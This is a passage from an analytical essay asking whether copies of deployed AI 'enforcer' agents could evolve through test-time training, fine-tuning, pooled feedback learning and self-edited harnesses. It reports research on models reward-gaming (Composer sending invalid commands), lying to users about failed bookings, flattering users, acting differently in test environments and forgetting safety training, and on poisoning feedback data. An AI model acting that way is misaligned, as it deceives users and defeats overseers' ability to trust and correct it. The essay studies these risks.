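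Saving the weights removes that limit. In one of Tandon and colleagues' models, with 760 million weights, the fast weights came to 88 million numbers, or 176 megabytes at two bytes each, so an agency could easily store a file for every session. If it only reloads each file at the post it came from, it extends the life of that copy. If it starts ten new copies from the file of its most successful enforcer, all ten begin with what that enforcer learned. Test-time training can then supply both variation and inheritance, and selection follows if the agency keeps choosing which files to copy and success correlates with a particular trait.

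The inheritance might still be weak, because the successors keep learning. Suppose a new copy starts from the saved value of 1.5 and then receives (1, −2) twice. It ends up at −1.125, while a copy that started from 0 would end up at −1.5. Only a quarter of the original difference is left, and after ten such inputs about a thousandth would be left. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.5, about 90 percent of the difference would survive the same ten inputs. A higher learning rate therefore makes copies diverge faster, but it also makes their successors lose the inherited differences faster.

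There is an exception for things the successors never encounter. If k is 0, the gradient is 0 and the fast weight doesn't change. In a real network, later training can disturb weights that seem unrelated, so the old weights would be less fully preserved. Still, a habit that an enforcer learned from a rare kind of attack might survive many rounds of copying because no later input corrected it. An agency that tested new copies only on common cases would also miss it.

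Sessions can influence a lineage even when the system deletes all their fast weights. Before releasing a TTT-E2E model, the developer runs many practice sessions, measures how well the model predicts after updating itself, and adjusts the starting weights to improve that result. The released model learns better because of these sessions, even though it keeps none of their fast weights. This resembles Frank's nonheritable learning, except that the developer calculates improvements to a single starting point instead of choosing among competing ones. If an agency scored the practice sessions by cases closed, it would run the same risk of releasing an enforcer that quickly learns to overreach.

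## What happens when copies are fine-tuned separately after release?

Fine-tuning means training a released model further on a smaller set of examples. Unlike most test-time training, it produces new weights that people intend to keep. If two customers fine-tune copies of one enforcer on their own cases, they end up with two lasting versions, and each customer can make as many copies of its version as it likes.

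Suppose a developer sells the same enforcer to a bank and to a cloud provider. The bank trains its copies on payment records and rewards them for waiting until they are sure, because freezing the wrong account is expensive. The cloud provider trains its copies on server logs and rewards them for shutting suspicious programs down early, because a feral AI might spread to a hundred of its machines in minutes. After a month, the two versions would probably treat the same program differently, even with identical instructions and tools.

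### Adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, so each customer's version takes up as much storage as the original. Many customers would choose a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains an adapter. Each layer of a network keeps its weights in grids of numbers, or matrices. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, LoRA leaves an original matrix W₀ alone and adds a correction to it:

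W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, and their product has the same shape as W₀. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the strength of the correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many.

Without an adapter, a layer might pass on two numbers unchanged, so that (1, 2) comes out as (1, 2). The bank's adapter might add half of the second number to the first, giving (2, 2). The cloud provider's might add half of the first to the second, giving (1, 2.5). Each correction has a rank of only 1, and W₀ is the same in both copies.

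The skeptic's premise that copies are identical would then be true of the largest file and false of the enforcers.

### Models that write their own training data

The bank and the cloud provider each chose what their enforcers trained on. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model write its own training data. Their system, SEAL, reads a passage, writes a "self-edit" (here, a list of things that follow from the passage), and trains an adapter on the material. To improve the self-edits, the researchers had the model write several for each passage, trained a temporary version of the model on each, and quizzed every version without showing it the passage. They then trained the model to write more self-edits like the one that led to the best score.

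A model with seven billion weights answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly before training on the passages, and 33.5 percent after training on their text alone. When it also trained on self-edits, which are training data it wrote itself, its score rose to 39.7 percent. After two rounds of practice at writing self-edits, it scored 47.0 percent, slightly above the 46.3 percent it reached with training data written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

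SEAL selects among self-edits rather than lasting copies of the model. SEAL discards the temporary versions after the quiz, but the model keeps a tendency to write material that is easy to learn from, much as in Frank's nonheritable learning.

Zweiger and colleagues suggest that an agent could write a self-edit after each interaction and use it to update its weights. An enforcer at the bank could do this after every case. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies that read the same case file would probably write different notes and diverge as they trained on them. Scoring the notes would be harder, because SEAL relies on questions with known answers, and a bank often doesn't know which feral AIs its enforcer missed. The researchers propose letting the model write its own test questions, but then the enforcer would be judging its notes by a test it wrote itself.

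*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, including the harness. But both SEAL and this follow-up limit self-edits to training data and settings such as the learning rate, so neither lets a model start new copies of itself.

### Forgetting safety training

Training a network on new material can make it worse at what it learned earlier, because the same weights store both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues applied a series of self-edits to a model, its scores on earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. After months of training on payment fraud, the bank's enforcer might likewise get worse at spotting tricks that feral AIs use only on servers.

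A model can also forget its safety training. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and half were harmless requests that sounded harmful. They then fine-tuned separate copies on harmless math problems, movie review sentences and programming tasks. Afterwards, the math copy gave unsafe answers to 66.0 percent of harmful requests, the programming copy to 46.4 percent, and the movie review copy to 6.2 percent.

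Three versions of one checkpoint came to differ by up to 60 percentage points in a trait that nobody was trying to change. If enforcers behaved similarly, the bank's copy and the cloud provider's copy could differ greatly in safety, even if their training data were equally benign.

To find the cause, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each training example pushed on a model's weights in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. The examples with the strongest push did the most damage to safety. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model with seven billion weights gave unsafe answers to 2.1 percent of harmful requests. That rose to 18.4 percent after training on the fifth of the examples with the strongest push, and to 5.8 percent after training on a fifth with a moderate push. The damaging examples often trained the model to give very short answers when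 it had learned to reply at length. Fine-tuning an enforcer on case files labeled only "hostile" or "harmless" would do the same.

The same researchers then fine-tuned three models on four tasks in a row: following general instructions, math, medical questions and reading comprehension. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on movie reviews, news articles and math. Safety fell in both sets of experiments, and each team's method prevented most of the loss. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received unsafe answers.

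| Work | Models and training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues | One model with 7 billion weights, after math, reviews and programming separately | 66.0, 6.2, 46.4 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 |
| Bach and colleagues | Three models with 4 to 8 billion weights, averaged over four tasks in sequence | 36.7, 44.2, 16.6 | 10.2, 18.3, 6.0 |
| Peng and colleagues | Four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, averaged over three separate tasks | 52.5, 66.0, 64.5, 42.2 | 10.8, 9.8, 24.2, 10.1 |

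The rows aren't directly comparable, because the teams used different starting models, harmful requests and judges. For example, after training on the same collection of movie reviews, a LLaMA2 model with seven billion weights gave unsafe answers to 6.2 percent of harmful requests in one set of tests, while a chat version gave unsafe answers to 59.9 percent in another. The size of the loss evidently depends on details that a customer fine-tuning an enforcer might not think to check.

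### What the protective methods leave exposed

The best overall method in *Unforgotten Safety*, dark experience replay or DER, reminds the model of its safety training as it learns something new. Before fine-tuning, the developer stores some safety examples together with the scores, z, that the model gave to each possible next word. Training then minimizes:

L = L_task + λ‖f(x) − z‖²

L_task is the error on the new task, f(x) is the model's current output for a stored example x, and λ sets the weight given to departures from the old scores. Storing 250 examples was enough to protect the model while it trained on 5,000 math problems.

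Bach and colleagues' method needs no safety examples. It trains only on examples that would change the weights about as much as the median example does, which increases computation by 51 percent. Peng and colleagues restrict weight changes to directions that barely affect the model's responses to harmful requests, and penalize changes to internal features linked to refusal.

DER lowered the average and also narrowed the gap between the three tasks from about 60 percentage points to 0.2, which left hardly any variation in this trait for selection to act on. The bank's caution and the cloud provider's haste would probably persist under DER, however, because the customers introduced those differences on purpose.

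When a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, DER kept unsafe answers below 6 percent on all three tasks, but the model refused 9 to 16 percent of safe requests that merely sounded dangerous, compared with about 1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Almost all of an enforcer's legitimate work sounds dangerous, so frequent refusals would make the enforcer much less useful.

A different method, which keeps the model's internal activity close to what it was before fine-tuning, caused far fewer refusals but failed abruptly. Unsafe answers rose from 2.7 percent when a tenth of the math training data was harmful to 55.6 percent when a fifth was. DER stayed at 3.5 percent in the same test. Peng and colleagues' method weakened more gradually, reaching 30.8 percent unsafe answers when half the data was harmful, compared with 82.0 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. These tests matter for enforcers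 because feral AIs might plant harmful examples in the bank's training data.

Most of this evidence, like that from test-time training, concerns whether chatbots refuse openly harmful requests, not whether an enforcer would exceed its mandate. The models were also small, and Peng and colleagues say they did not test much larger ones or subtler failures. Size could matter, since the two largest models in Antonelli and colleagues' tests barely changed unless an attacker chose their training data. A developer would need to measure overreach directly, before and after each customer's fine-tuning.

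### How a change passes from one version to another

The simplest way to pass on fine-tuning is to copy the tuned weights. If the bank opens a new office and starts fifty enforcers from its own adapter, all fifty inherit everything the adapter contains. But the bank can't count on the adapter to work with a new base model from the developer, because an adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights.

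Merging combines two tuned versions into one. *Unforgotten Safety* describes a method called MagMax, which calculates how far each version has moved from the base model and keeps the larger change for each weight. Suppose the bank's fine-tuning changed two weights by +0.5 and −0.1, while the cloud provider's changed them by −0.2 and +0.4. The merged version would get +0.5 and +0.4, before a final scaling. Because the method selects changes by size and not by how well each enforcer does its job, a version that fine-tuning has moved a long way will dominate the result even if it performs badly.

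Merging doesn't reliably preserve the strengths of both models. When Alssum and colleagues used MagMax to combine safety training with math training, unsafe answers fell from 66.0 percent to 16.0 percent, still far above DER's 0.5 percent. When they combined safety training with programming, the model solved 14.6 percent of the test problems, compared with 20.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

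Distillation passes on a model's behavior without copying its weights. A student model trains on the outputs of a teacher, which may be finished text or the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word. If the cloud provider trained its next enforcer on the bank's case reports, the new version would inherit from the enforcers at both companies. The provider could first remove reports that describe bad behavior, but experiments on subliminal learning suggest that the behavior might still be passed on.

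### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. As Nief and colleagues describe the experiment, a teacher model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers. The researchers discard anything that isn't a properly formatted number sequence and train a student on the rest, without the instructions. The student is then more likely to name cats when asked for its favorite animal.

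Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the common origin of teacher and student. As an invented example, suppose that one weight, w, affects both the numbers a model writes and how much it likes cats, and that w starts at 1 in both teacher and student. Training the teacher to love cats moves its w to 1.5, which also changes its numbers slightly. Training the student to match those numbers moves its w toward 1.5 as well, so it comes to like cats more. If the student used separate weights for numbers and cats, matching the numbers would not have this effect.

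The effect is much stronger between models that share a base model, as all the copies in an enforcer lineage do, but it doesn't strictly require one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers with a favorite animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from a model without one. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, which has 160 million weights, 97 percent of the students showed a stronger preference for the animal than any control did. The typical gain among these students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had started from different random weights and were trained on the data in a different order, 19 percent of the students beat every control, and the typical gain was 0.8 points.

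A common base therefore seems to make transfer much stronger, at least in small models, without being essential. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a 35-billion-weight model. A teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to general instructions. Training on those answers improved letter counting in a student built on the same base model, but not in one built on a different base, even though the second student could learn the skill when trained on it directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that this happens because the internal shift that produces a trait is partly specific to each model, so other models gain less from imitating its effects.

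Ordinary prose may pass biases even between models that don't share a common base. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a set of concise answers passed biases between different families of models, and none of the defenses they tried reliably detected the biases in the data. This could also happen with the bank's case reports, which would be prose. Sharing only numerical risk scores might not be safe either, since in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) a model's numerical labels for an unrelated task passed on some of its visual preferences.

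Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that it doesn't occur reliably for all biases, models and training choices. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA. In their tests, it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, got a preference to transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights of a small Pythia model. This shows that an adapter isn't always necessary, but not how often the effect would occur in a large model without one.

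Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on context. In one test, they trained a student with its usual opening instructions. It named the wolf as its favorite animal 50.4 percent of the time when tested with the same instructions and 12.9 percent of the time without them, not far above the original model's 8.9 percent. Enforcers from one developer might well share their opening instructions, which would help a trait appear at every site. An auditor who tested the enforcer under different instructions could miss the trait completely.

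Most of these experiments are about favorite animals, and a tendency to exceed a mandate might transfer more easily or less easily than a preference of that kind. If the bank's enforcer had picked up such a tendency, the cloud provider's enforcer could acquire some of it from case reports that never mention an unauthorized search. Deleting the incriminating reports from the training data would therefore not guarantee that the next enforcer was free of the tendency.

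### Who gets copied

Separate fine-tuning meets two of Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The versions vary, and later versions can inherit the differences through copied weights, merging or training data. It doesn't meet the third, which is that some versions leave more successors than others. If the bank and the cloud provider each keep fifty enforcers and retrain only their own, the two versions can diverge for years without either becoming more common.

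Suppose ten new customers arrive, and the developer lets each choose a tuned version to start from. All ten pick the cloud provider's because it has stopped the most feral AIs. That version and its descendants now guard eleven of the twelve sites, and its tendency to shut programs down early has spread, even though no customer asked for it. If the customers had looked first at how many harmless programs each version had shut down, they might all have chosen the bank's version, and its caution would have spread instead.

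Customers could also spread the habit without copying any weights. If they all kept their own enforcers but trained them on the cloud provider's case reports, the provider's enforcer would have the most influence on the next generation. The habit would be passed on less exactly and would be harder to trace, because none of the customers' weights would have been copied from the provider's enforcer.

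Separate fine-tuning also removes a limit in the example of the hundred enforcers, where copying alone could never make the average enforcer riskier than the riskiest copies. Each of the ten new customers trains its version further, and one of them may produce an enforcer hastier than any before it, which later customers may then choose. Forgetting works against this buildup, since each round of training can erase part of what a version inherited, but it would do little to erase a habit that every customer's training kept rewarding.

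## What is selected when one model learns from every copy's feedback?

In pooled feedback learning, a developer keeps a single version of an enforcer and trains it on feedback from all its copies, whereas fine-tuning each copy separately would produce many increasingly different versions. Each copy works on its own cases and sends back a record of what it did and what happened. The developer scores the outcomes, uses the pooled scores to update one checkpoint, and installs the new weights in every copy. If one copy encounters a trick at a bank in the morning, the update can change how every other copy behaves by evening.

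The copies have identical weights before each update and identical weights after it, so the Price equation shows no selection among them. But the feedback makes some of the model's behaviors more common and others rarer. Developers also test rival checkpoints on users and give the winner to everyone, so the checkpoints compete to be copied.

### A new model every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described this loop in two of its products. One is Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and sometimes shows the prediction as a suggestion. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a lot of data about which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns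 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 25 percent. Training on this reward therefore teaches the model to show nothing when p is below 25 percent.

The training method, policy gradient, makes actions that earned a high reward more likely and actions that earned a low one less likely. It needs some randomness in what the model does. It also needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each update to users before it can compute the next one. Rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

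C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported the new Tab model's release in September 2025. The model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. Most of the gain in acceptance rate came from the model making fewer bad suggestions. An enforcer could similarly raise its success rate by leaving doubtful cases alone, but some of those cases would be feral AIs.

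Cursor then applied the method to Composer, a model that writes and edits code as an agent. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the announcement to March 2026. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns them into rewards, updates the weights, and tests the result before release. The cycle takes about five hours. In trials with users, the share of edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. At Composer's fastest pace, an enforcer would receive new weights about 1,750 times a year, compared with 365 for nightly updates.

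Most large chatbots change more slowly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes how a company might collect feedback, train a new version, evaluate it and then release it in separate phases. But laboratories are interested in removing this separation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google was looking into models that keep learning from real-world use after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026).

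Researchers have also begun to publish the necessary tools. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, connected many users' agents to one model on a central server. The model keeps answering requests while it trains. Another model scores each action by what happened next. For example, a passing test raises the score, and a user having to ask again lowers it. If the user's reply contains a correction, the system turns it into a hint and trains the model to answer without the hint as it would have with it. In tests with simulated users, the model adapted to individual preferences in about ten sessions. *CLaaS* (2026) presents a similar service that loads new weights into a running server. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents a method that extracts lessons from written feedback, since real deployments rarely provide numerical scores.

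One argument for learning from copies' feedback is commercial. *Position* (2026) argues that a developer who mostly ignores the rewards a system receives after release gives up performance indefinitely. However, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the view that models may soon be able to keep six months of work experience in their context, without updating any weights.

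### Whose experience counts most?

Since the developer computes one update from everyone's cases, copies that supply more cases have more influence on it:

g = (n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ + … + n_k g_k) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_k)

There are k copies. Copy i supplies nᵢ scored cases, which on average would change the weights by gᵢ. The overall change is g.

Suppose ninety enforcers at quiet sites handle 100 cases a day each, while ten at cloud providers handle 1,500 each. The ten supply 15,000 of the 24,000 cases, or 62.5 percent. If each cloud provider case pushes the model toward shutting programs down early (+1) and each other case pushes it away (−1), the average push is +0.25. All hundred enforcers then shut programs down sooner, although that was a mistake at the ninety quiet sites. If the developer gave every site equal weight, the average would be −0.8 and the enforcers would wait longer.

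The model learns only from scored cases, and feedback can be very uneven. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn heart emojis, which users could attach to its messages. About 0.1 percent of messages got one, and these were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. People who used the chatbot for other things had much less influence on what it learned.

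A large network could learn to be hasty when the input looks like a cloud provider's logs and patient when it looks like a bank's, rather than settle on one average behavior. But behavior learned in one context can spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. A reward meant to encourage that personality also tended to favor answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, goblin mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality.

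The habit also continued after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and many of its training examples contained goblins or gremlins. The reward came from OpenAI's own training rather than users' ratings, but pooled feedback could spread an enforcer's habits in a similar way. Rewarding haste at ten cloud providers might make the bank's copies hastier too, and later versions might learn it from old case reports.

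### Selection among behaviors

The hundred enforcers in the earlier example started out exceeding their mandate in 1 percent of cases. Let p be that chance, and suppose it depends on a single weight θ through the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If exceeding the mandate earns r₁ on average and respecting it earns r₂, a policy gradient update changes θ in proportion to:

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the behavior, so the formula resembles the selection term in the Price equation, with behaviors in place of individuals. If p is 0, nothing changes, because training can't reward a behavior that never occurs. Pooling feedback across copies makes rare behaviors easier to learn from. If each copy handles 100 cases a day and exceeds its mandate in about one of them, a hundred copies would together supply about a hundred examples a day.

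If r₁ − r₂ and the learning rate are both 1, p rises from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 110 updates, or 23 days at five hours per update, and then continues toward 1. These numbers are arbitrary, but the absence of a ceiling doesn't depend on their exact values. Copying alone could never raise the average above the level of the riskiest copies, but reinforcement can take the whole force far beyond anything any copy did at the start.

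Cursor has disclosed two cases in which Composer learned to exploit its reward. The company had been discarding examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, since this avoided a penalty. Cursor then began counting these commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This would have sharply reduced the number of edits, but Cursor noticed it through monitoring and changed the reward.

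Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. That seems right for programmers, who can usually tell whether they got the code they wanted. The argument is less convincing when users can't see what the model did.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested such a case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a Llama model with eight billion weights on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another model filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The lies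 stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

In another setting, users asked for support with harmful habits such as drug use, and only 2 percent of them rewarded the model for encouraging the habit. The model learned to recognize those users from background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. The researchers designed the settings to reward bad behavior, so the results don't show how often this would happen with real users. But they show that a single set of weights can produce very different behavior toward different people. If an enforcer overreached at only 2 percent of its sites, an auditor could confirm that every copy had the same weights, inspect several sites, and find nothing wrong.

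### Selection among rival checkpoints

In an A/B test, a developer gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. If the versions are checkpoints and the developer releases the winner to everyone, the checkpoints meet Lewontin's conditions, as they do whenever a developer releases the best of several candidates. In an A/B test, though, users' reactions help decide which candidate is best.

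Han and colleagues compared three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, each of which answered at least a million prompts from real users. They trained the versions identically except for how much weight they gave to receiving hearts from users. Compared with the version that gave hearts no weight, the moderate version received 9.7 percent more and the aggressive one 28 percent more. But the moderate version was 4 percent worse on a measure of helpfulness, and the aggressive one was 16 percent worse. The aggressive version also sometimes said goodbye in message after message. Users often give hearts at the end of a conversation, so saying goodbye had become a way to get them. Choosing by hearts alone would have favored the aggressive version, but Han and colleagues thought the moderate one struck a better balance.

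Rare traits are also hard to measure in a trial. Even with a million prompts per version, the 9.7 percent rise in hearts only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. Suppose one enforcer exceeds its mandate in 1 percent of cases and its rival in 1.1 percent. Even if an agency detected every violation, it would need about 80,000 cases from each to tell them apart by the same test. If the rival also closed 55 percent of its cases instead of 50, about 800 cases from each would show that difference, so the agency would learn which enforcer closes more cases long before it learned which one exceeds its mandate more often.

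OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, involved both reinforcement and competition among checkpoints. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

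*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred a candidate called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the user metrics. It finished rolling out HH on April 25. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery, and on April 28 OpenAI began reverting fully to the previous version, GG.

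HH went from a small trial to a service with 500 million weekly users, the figure in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, largely because people in the trial liked how it treated them. Flattery isn't always deception, but a deceptive trait that pleased users could spread in the same way. This counts against Boudry's claim that a deployed model's spread doesn't depend at all on how successfully it deceives anyone.

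The quick reversal supports Boudry's point that developers act against bad traits once they notice them. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG anyway to preserve that version's gains in math, science and coding. An unwanted trait can survive selection by people if it comes in the same checkpoint as something they value.

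### What would an enforcer's score reward?

Nobody appears to have published results from enforcers trained on pooled feedback, so any claim about them is an inference from results on coding assistants and chatbots. An agency would probably score its enforcers on threats stopped, complaints, speed and computing costs. Any of these measures could reward overreach or leniency.

| Score | How it could reward overreach | How it could reward leniency |
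|---|---|---|
| Threats stopped | Searching without authority, or shutting down harmless programs that nobody checks afterward | Leaving open the hole a feral AI came through, so that it returns and counts again |
| Few complaints | Concealing a shutdown so that the owner doesn't know whom to blame | Sparing any program whose owner is likely to complain |
| Speed | Shutting a program down before finishing the investigation | Calling a hard case harmless to close it quickly |
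| Low computing costs | Blocking a whole network instead of examining each program | Skipping the expensive searches needed to find well-hidden feral AIs |

Combining the scores would help only if the agency could detect mistakes. Suppose a correct shutdown scores 1, a wrongful one scores −1, and doing nothing scores 0. By the same reasoning as for Tab, the enforcer does best by acting whenever a program is more than 50 percent likely to be hostile. If the agency detects only one wrongful shutdown in ten and scores the rest 0, the average penalty is 0.1 and the threshold falls to about 9 percent. If it instead counts every shutdown without a complaint as a success, a wrongful one scores 0.8 on average, and the enforcer does best by shutting down every program.

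Complaints can also make an enforcer too lenient. The operators of feral AIs might pose as innocent customers and persuade the agency to count half of all correct shutdowns as wrongful. A correct shutdown would then score 0 on average, while a wrongful one would still score -1, so the enforcer would do best by never acting. Even honest feedback can be biased toward leniency. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting hearts sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users rarely reward a chatbot for turning them down. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward. Owners of shut-down programs probably wouldn't reward justified shutdowns either, so an agency would similarly need independent audits.

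Doing nothing earns 0 in these examples because no one reports a feral AI that goes unnoticed. Composer exploited a similar gap by asking clarifying questions, and an enforcer could do much the same by referring every hard case to a human analyst. Composer's users would notice that they had no code, but a hospital might not learn for months that a feral AI was using its servers.

### How the hunted could shape the training data

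Feral AIs would have a much stronger reason to mislead an enforcer than people have to mislead a code editor. Williams and colleagues note that some users may give feedback strategically to encourage harmful behavior, and that users could train a model to misbehave only with users who match their own profile.

Suppose 100 enforcers each handle 100 cases a day, and a feral AI sends 10,000 harmless decoy programs to one site. The decoys make up about half of the next day's training data. They all have the same unusual file name, and each shutdown leads to a complaint, which the agency upholds because the program was harmless. Training then teaches the enforcer to leave programs with that name alone, and the next update spreads this exemption to all 100 sites. The feral AI can now use the name itself. If each site had trained its own enforcer, the trick would have worked at only one site.

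An agency could limit every site to an equal share of the training data, which would reduce the decoys' influence from half to about 1 percent. But the enforcers would then learn less from a site under a real attack. Pooling the data helps defenders too, because a method that catches a feral AI at one site can reach the other ninety-nine within hours.

Feral AIs would affect the training data even without planting anything in it, because those that nobody detects provide no examples. The enforcers would learn from the AIs they catch and keep improving against those kinds, while the survivors at every site at once would increasingly be the kinds they miss.

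Tests before each release might not reveal the problem. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says that the model can sometimes tell whether it is in a simulated environment and behaves differently there. An enforcer that learned to make the same distinction could stay within its mandate in every test and exceed it once deployed.

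## Can enforcers evolve while their weights stay frozen?

An agency could avoid all these changes to the weights by never retraining its enforcers. But an enforcer consists of a model and a harness, and in many recent systems the model can edit the harness. Copies with identical weights can then learn different things, and an operator can pass on what one copy learned by copying a few files. So frozen weights alone are not enough to support the skeptical case.

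### What a harness can carry

*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes an agent as a fixed model, F_θ, working with a harness that changes over time, H_n. In simplified form, the agent's action on a case x is:

a = F_θ(x, H_n)

Freezing the weights fixes θ, but the harness H_n can still change. An enforcer's harness might include a prompt stating its mandate, notes on past cases, and saved procedures (skills) for recurring jobs such as tracing where a program came from. It would also include tools such as a network scanner, and the code that decides how often to retry a search and what checks the result. Changing any of these can alter what the enforcer does.

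The agent can make such changes while it works. Live-SWE-Agent, a programming agent covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), modifies its own tools during a job. After each case, the method in *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) revises the notes the agent consulted for that case.

Suppose ten of the hundred enforcers write in their notes that searching a neighboring computer without permission closes cases faster, and this note raises their chance of exceeding their mandate from 0.01 to 0.05. If the agency makes more copies of the enforcers that closed more cases, and gives each copy its parent's notes, the Price equation gives the same result as when the habit was in the weights.

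Notes can also spread without new copies. If every enforcer that has the note passes it each day to one that doesn't have it, the number with the note goes from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, and reaches all 100 on the fourth day. The selection term in the Price equation is zero if we count enforcers as the individuals, because each enforcer has continued as itself. When we count notes instead, there is selection if something about this note made enforcers more likely to share it than other notes. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files. This shows that information can pass between copies without a weight update, but it isn't evidence of selection.

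### Agents that rewrite their own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which programming agents produce modified versions of themselves. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. In practice, most changes can't be proven to be improvements, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests them instead.

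It starts with one agent, made of a frozen language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round then has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
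4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

The child inherits its parent's code along with the edit. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Some edits let the agent view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, or make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

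All three of Lewontin's conditions hold here, even though nobody changed the weights. The agents' code varies, children inherit it, and agents with higher scores tend to have more children. Each parent studies its failures and tries to fix them, so the edits are not random mutations. In the Price equation, the effect of the edits belongs in the transmission term, and the preference for high-scoring parents belongs in the selection term.

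The archive also mattered. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents before scores rose again. A version of the system that always built on the latest working agent did worse, because one bad edit made later progress harder.

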